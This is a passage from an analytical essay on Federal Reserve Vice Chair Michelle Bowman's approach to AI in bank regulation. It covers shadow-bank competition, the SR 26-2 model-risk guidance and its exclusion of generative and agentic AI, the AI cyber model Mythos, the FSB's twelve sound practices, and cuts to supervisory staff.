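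However, a later paper by the same team, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022), found that shadow banks replace banks in making loans that are easy to sell but are limited in lending that requires a firm to keep the loans on its own books. The online mortgage lenders relied almost entirely on support from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. Without such a buyer, a nonbank needs another source of money to take over the banks' business.

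### From capital rules to AI rules

The mortgage study supports Bowman's general claim that burdens on banks can move lending elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about AI. A capital rule makes the loan itself more expensive, and a bank can avoid the cost only by lending less. If a rule makes lending with AI more expensive, the bank can go back to an older method and keep the customer. Business would move on a large scale only if AI gave nonbanks a big enough advantage in price, speed or accuracy. That may happen, but we can't predict how soon from the mortgage figures.

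Testing and documenting a model costs about the same whether a bank uses it for a thousand loans or a million, so strict rules would burden small banks most. Some might buy a tested product from a supplier, and others might lose customers to larger banks, but in either case the lending would stay within regulated banks.

Two pieces of evidence are closer to the kind of pressure Bowman worries about. One is the fourth change in the mortgage study, in which banks cut lending after moving to a different supervisor. The other concerns loans to companies that already had a lot of debt. Seru recounted that in 2013 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC issued guidance on how much debt was acceptable. The guidance kept large banks out of the riskiest deals, and nonbanks made those loans instead. This was guidance rather than a capital rule, so examiners' expectations about AI could plausibly have a similar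 effect. But Seru did not separate the guidance's effect from the other reasons for nonbanks' growth.

Europe shows that strict rules do not always drive customers away from banks. Seru observed in 2019 that technology firms had hardly disrupted European retail banking, even though regulators there had also raised capital requirements. This was partly because the newcomers lacked the banks' data on customers' transactions. Many uses of AI in finance depend on the same kind of data, so banks have some protection from new competitors while they control it.

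Some activity may also leave banks even if no new rules are adopted. In February 2025, Barr warned that nonbanks may adopt generative AI faster and take more risks with it, which could move lending and other financial activity to less regulated and less transparent firms. Competition might then lead banks to adopt AI too aggressively. In his April speech, he said that young financial technology firms have no old computer systems to work around and usually concentrate on one product. Lighter rules for banks would not remove those advantages.

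### Rules for banks and nonbanks alike

If the problem is that rules burden only banks, regulators can lighten the rules for banks or extend them to nonbanks. Bowman has mostly worked on lightening them. The agencies' March 2026 capital proposals would lower the risk weight on banks' loans to financially strong companies from 100 percent to 65 percent, so banks would need less capital for each loan. The proposals would also ease the treatment of mortgage servicing.

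Barr has voted against Bowman's changes to the rules for large banks. In *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, a June 2026 speech about capital and supervision rather than AI, Barr (2026) argued that the answer is "not to regulate banks less, but to regulate unsafe practices at nonbanks more". He said banks had committed more than $2.6 trillion in credit to other financial firms by the second half of 2025, so they need to be strong enough to withstand trouble at those firms. He also warned of a race to the bottom, in which nonbanks respond to looser bank rules by taking even more risk.

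Barr and Bowman are closer on AI than their votes suggest. In April 2025, Barr asked regulators to learn about the technology, use it themselves, and update existing standards on model risk where appropriate. He also wanted banks to choose suppliers that are open about how they develop AI tools. He and Bowman differ mainly in which mistake they fear more. At a conference in Singapore that November, Barr worried that the United States would "lower our guardrails" too far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025).

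Barr's reply is a good answer to the argument that strict rules push activity out of banks. Fair-lending law already applies to online lenders as well as banks, so a lender cannot escape it by giving up a bank charter. An AI rule that also covered every lender, such as a requirement to test credit models for accuracy, would give customers no reason to leave banks. Bowman's own principle that the same activity with the same risk should face the same expectations favors this kind of coverage.

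But a common rule would not remove the whole difference between banks and other lenders. Federal examiners visit banks regularly, while a state-licensed lender may see its regulator much less often, so complying with the same rule could still cost a bank more. A common rule also would not resolve Bowman's first claim. If it were badly designed, it would hold back useful AI at every lender instead of only at banks, leaving customers with nowhere else to go. Her call to understand AI before regulating it would then matter even more.

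Bowman can also argue that until Congress extends banking law to nonbanks, a strict rule for banks alone could make matters worse. That is a good reason for the Fed to be careful, but Congress can act, as it did for stablecoins in the GENIUS Act. Bowman praised that law in her June testimony as a chance to bring innovation into the regulated banking system with safeguards. However, her written statements to the House and Senate committees in 2026 did not ask Congress to extend banks' standards to the nonbanks she complained about.

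## What she has done about AI as the Fed's head of supervision

Bowman's most important step on AI as Vice Chair has been to exclude generative and agentic AI from federal guidance on model risk management. The Fed, the OCC and the FDIC made this change when they replaced their existing guidance on April 17, 2026. In 2024 she had listed model risk among the areas where existing standards already covered AI.

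### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Fed and the OCC issued the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. It defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. Banks were supposed to keep a list of their models and have them checked by people who had not built them. For a model that predicts loan defaults, a checker would question the choice of data, test the model on loans not used to build it, and later compare its predictions with actual defaults.

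SR 11-7 was not binding, but Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that banks invested heavily in regular validation, documentation and dedicated teams to follow it. It also cites industry feedback and recent OCC commentary that the guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially at community banks.

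The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, keeps the main ideas but is less demanding of banks. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a small fraction of all US banks. They also promise not to criticize banks for not following it, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The guidance also defines models more narrowly, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, thought the agencies wanted to reduce the number of systems covered and reassure banks that had been unsure which tools counted as models.

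A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems through its own risk management. Other kinds of AI, such as machine-learning models that score borrowers, remain covered.

### A poor fit removed, or a gap opened

Bowman explained the exclusion ten days later, in the speech she gave on April 27 and published on May 1. She said supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies like AI may need a different approach. She expected banks' other risk-management practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI.

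Orrick's account supports her complaint about overreach in general, but she gave no example of an AI tool that examiners had wrongly treated as a model. Overreach is a reason to restrain examiners, which the agencies did by ruling out criticism and leaving out most smaller banks. It does not explain why a large bank should have guidance for its older models and none for its generative AI. Bowman could answer that banks have learned to treat guidance as binding whatever it says, so they would not trust a promise not to criticize them, but that objection would apply to the guidance for ordinary models too.

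Novelty is a better reason. Checkers can compare a predicted default rate with the real one, but they have no single correct summary of a contract to check against. A supplier may update a language model without the bank's knowledge, so last month's tests may no longer apply. An agent can go wrong through steps that each look reasonable. The guidance is about "quantitative estimates", so it probably wouldn't cover a tool that drafts letters even without the footnote.

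Much of SR 26-2 would still be useful for such tools. It advises banks to be clear about a model's purpose and limits, monitor its performance, and give independent experts enough standing to have it changed. It also covers products whose suppliers keep the code and data secret, as is usual with generative AI. The agencies could have kept these principles for generative AI and dropped only the tests that do not suit it.

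The exclusion also conflicts with Bowman's technology agnosticism. Suppose a large bank uses an ordinary machine-learning model to score small businesses that apply for loans. SR 26-2 applies to that model. If the bank switches to a language model that reads each application and produces a score, the applicants face the same decision, but the guidance no longer applies. The bank might instead use a language model to turn each business plan into a number and feed that number into the old model. SR 26-2 does not define generative AI, so the bank and its examiner would have to work out whether the exclusion covers this arrangement. An exemption based on a definition of AI thus causes the same sort of trouble that Bowman warned in 2024 would come from rules based on one.

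How much protection has been lost is less clear. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now sort out many concerns for themselves, particularly about agentic AI. It cites a 978 percent rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The figure is weak evidence about banks, and the count started from a year when hardly anyone used the technology. American Banker's June opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes the opposite view of the footnote, arguing that general expectations about risk management still apply, auditors will still follow the data, and other regulations on what banks do with AI's output have not changed. This is mostly right, but the CFPB had already decided in April to remove the effects test from its fair-lending regulation.

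SR 26-2 is not enforceable for any model, so the banks have lost advice rather than a legal duty. Examiners have also lost a shared list of questions to ask about generative AI, and their remaining powers work best after something has gone wrong. Bowman said the Fed was giving priority to problems that cause banks to fail, but an AI agent that wrongly rejects customers' complaints could do a lot of harm without putting a bank at risk of failure.

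The agencies have so far put little in the guidance's place. When they issued the guidance, they were planning a separate request for information on AI, according to David (2026), writing on a software company's blog. Such a request collects views but gives banks no instructions, and the agencies had already made one in 2021. State regulators have gone further. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, including many that the Fed also examines, so some Fed-supervised banks may get detailed questions about AI from their state examiner before they get them from the Fed.

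Bowman can fairly say that the exclusion is provisional and fits her preference for waiting. But she also wants regulators to understand a technology and look for gaps before they act, and removing guidance is an action. The agencies cited supervisory experience and industry feedback as reasons for the revision as a whole, but SR 26-2 contains no analysis of which risks the exclusion would leave uncovered.

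### The guidance on outside suppliers

Most banks buy or rent generative AI, so the guidance on third-party risk management now matters more. The three agencies issued the current version in June 2023. It covers each stage of a supplier relationship, from planning and background checks through the contract and monitoring to termination. Bowman, who was a governor but not yet head of supervision, voted against it because she thought it did too little to help small banks.

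In April 2026, Bowman said the agencies were working to update and simplify this guidance, which she called vague in its scope and application. She wanted it to reflect actual and future risks without preventing banks from trying new tools, but she gave no date. On December 1, the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, listed third-party risk management among the areas where his agency had acted to help community banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital* (2026). He said these actions, together with changes to capital, examination cycles and supervisory standards, had freed an estimated $64 billion in capital. That figure measures relief for banks, not improvement in how they manage their suppliers.

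Clearer guidance could help a small bank that has no lawyers to negotiate with a large AI company. For example, it could state what the bank should find out about changes to the model and when the bank may rely on another organization's tests. But if the agencies mainly shorten the guidance, banks will get less advice on generative AI from both documents. Bowman's claim that existing frameworks are enough depends heavily on how this rewrite turns out.

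### Mythos and the threat from outside

In her April speech, Bowman also discussed a danger that banks face regardless of how they use AI. Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, finds weaknesses in software. A bank can use it to find and repair flaws in its own systems, but a criminal could use it to find the same flaws and break in. Bowman said AI tools were evolving much earlier than many had expected, and that their risks and benefits were now "more tangible and clear".

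Bowman described Mythos mainly as a faster way to find flaws. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but was unsure how much the model improved the ability to find them in practice. If the gain is mainly in exploiting flaws, the balance may favor attackers more than Bowman's account implies, because a working exploit is more useful to a thief than to a bank.

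Her usual questions about how a bank uses AI are of little use here. A bank that uses no AI would pass easily, but attackers could still use AI to break into it. Her broader point about existing rules holds up better. Banks must protect customers' data and report serious computer incidents to their federal regulator within 36 hours, whether or not the attacker used AI. But AI may force banks to react faster, and a repair schedule that satisfied examiners last year may now be too slow.

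Earlier in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Fed Chair Jerome Powell had called a meeting of the largest banks to discuss the model. Bowman praised the meeting and set out three steps for regulators:

- follow new developments and coordinate across the government
- communicate regularly with banks about the particular risks of new technology
- keep reviewing their own approach, with feedback from banks, suppliers and other experts

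None of these steps requires banks to do anything, and she set no deadlines. That was reasonable in April, when regulators were still learning what Mythos could do. But Bowman also said that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to the model, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations, and her steps don't address this. Bank regulation cannot make an AI company share a defensive tool with a small bank, and she did not say who should be responsible for doing so.

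She returned to the subject on September 29, at the Fed's annual cyber workshop for community banks. She said directors and managers should be active in preventing incidents, but that oversight should fit a bank's size and complexity, according to American Banker. She was asking more of banks than in her April speech, since prevention concerns what they do before an attack. Fitting oversight to a bank's size is harder for cybersecurity than for most risks. A small bank holds less money, but its customers' data is just as useful to criminals, who can use AI to attack many small targets cheaply. This approach works best here if examiners require less paperwork from a small bank and look closely at the company that runs its software, since that company often serves many other banks too.

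Information sharing also depends on Congress. Maxine Waters, the top Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, warned on December 1 that the law allowing financial firms to share information about cyberattacks could expire that month. Her statement, *The American People Sent a Clear Message to Congress* (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026), also mentions recent breaches at suppliers to JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard. She blamed AI for worsening a wave of attacks but did not say it had played a part in those breaches.

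### Twelve practices from the Financial Stability Board

Bowman has been more willing to support written advice on AI at the FSB. When she set priorities for its committee on supervision and regulation in late 2025, she started work on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Hern Shin Ho of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the work, with help from the US Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In April, she expected a draft in the third quarter of 2026, but it came out on June 10.

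The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contains 12 practices. Four concern the whole firm. A firm's board should set and oversee its direction on AI, and the firm should have a framework for managing AI risks, make clear who is responsible for what, and ensure its staff keep learning. Six apply to particular uses of AI. A firm should judge how material and risky each use is, choose a suitable model, keep its data accurate and secure, consider how far it can explain the results, test and monitor performance, and arrange human oversight. The last two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers, including the danger of many firms depending on the same few suppliers.

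Under these practices, a bank that wanted an AI agent to handle disputed card payments would first decide how much harm a wrong decision could do. It would test the agent on past disputes and then monitor its results. It might let the agent refund small sums but require an employee to approve any refusal. It would also plan for the supplier's service failing. If the bank could not explain the agent's decisions well enough, it would choose a more explainable system or add other safeguards.

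The FSB describes the practices as a menu rather than an international standard, and following them does not release a firm from local law. In *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), delivered at an FSB event on July 7, Bowman stressed materiality and proportionality. Materiality means that a firm should say specifically how it uses AI and whether that use matters to its business or legal duties, and that supervisors should scrutinize low-risk uses less. Proportionality means that controls suited to a large bank with complex AI may be wrong for a small one with simple tools. She asked for comments on anything too prescriptive and on material risks the draft had missed. The comment period ran until July 22, and she wanted a final version later in the year for the G20, the group of major economies that the United States was chairing.

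Sorting uses by materiality is sensible, but GAO's review had shown that banks do much of the sorting themselves, and they have a reason to call uses immaterial because those uses get lighter treatment. Examiners would need to check a sample of these judgments, including some uses that the bank had called immaterial.

Bowman can defend the practices even though they are specific to AI, because she objects to binding rules for AI as such, and these are optional and organized around particular uses. They also come with case studies from firms that already use AI, so they are based on what works rather than on speculation about what might go wrong. The 2019 statement on cash-flow data that she praised in Salzburg similarly showed banks how they could do something new.

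By Bowman's own account, though, examiners turned SR 11-7, which was also nonbinding guidance, into something stricter. The FSB "strongly" encourages boards and senior managers to consult its practices, and Bowman described the draft in July as "clear guidance to all institutions". Examiners could easily start asking banks why they had skipped a particular practice. If she wants the practices to remain optional, the Fed should tell its examiners how they may use them.

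The FSB's work also weakens the case for leaving generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2. The practices cover both, and address materiality, testing, monitoring and suppliers, as SR 26-2 does for older models. If a committee that Bowman chairs could produce usable advice on generative and agentic AI within months, the systems' novelty was not a good enough reason for the US agencies to offer none. The FSB expects to refine its practices, and the agencies could adopt them as optional guidance and change them as the technology develops.

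### Fewer supervisors

Bowman's argument depends on regulators understanding AI. Yet news organizations reported in October 2025 that she planned to cut the staff of the Board's supervision and regulation division by about 30 percent, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026, mostly through retirements and voluntary departures. The division sets policy and directs supervision from Washington. Most of the Fed's examiners work for its 12 regional Reserve Banks, so the plan would not reduce the number of people examining banks by 30 percent.

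A smaller staff can still have more expertise if the Fed replaces generalists with people who know AI. Examining minor paperwork less often would also free some time. But relying on voluntary departures to make this change is risky, because people with good offers elsewhere are the most likely to leave, and anyone who understands both banking and AI has many such offers.

Bowman's evidence that the Fed's expertise is growing consists mostly of contact with banks, such as the regular discussions with bankers she described in April. These conversations are valuable, and a banker may speak more openly to a supervisor who is not looking for violations. But they give the Fed the banks' view of their own systems. To check that view, the Fed needs people who can test a model themselves, and Bowman did not say how many it has.

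Waters attacked the regulators on this point in December. According to House Financial Services Committee Democrats, she said they were "laying off bank examiners" and loosening safeguards when cyberattacks required stronger oversight. House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Oversight of Prudential Regulators* lists Bowman as a witness, along with the heads of the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA. Waters gave no numbers and did not single out the Fed, so her statement is weak evidence about its examiners. She also said the committee's work would change in January, after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Its members could then ask Bowman how many of the Fed's supervisors can test an AI model, and how many could when she took the job.
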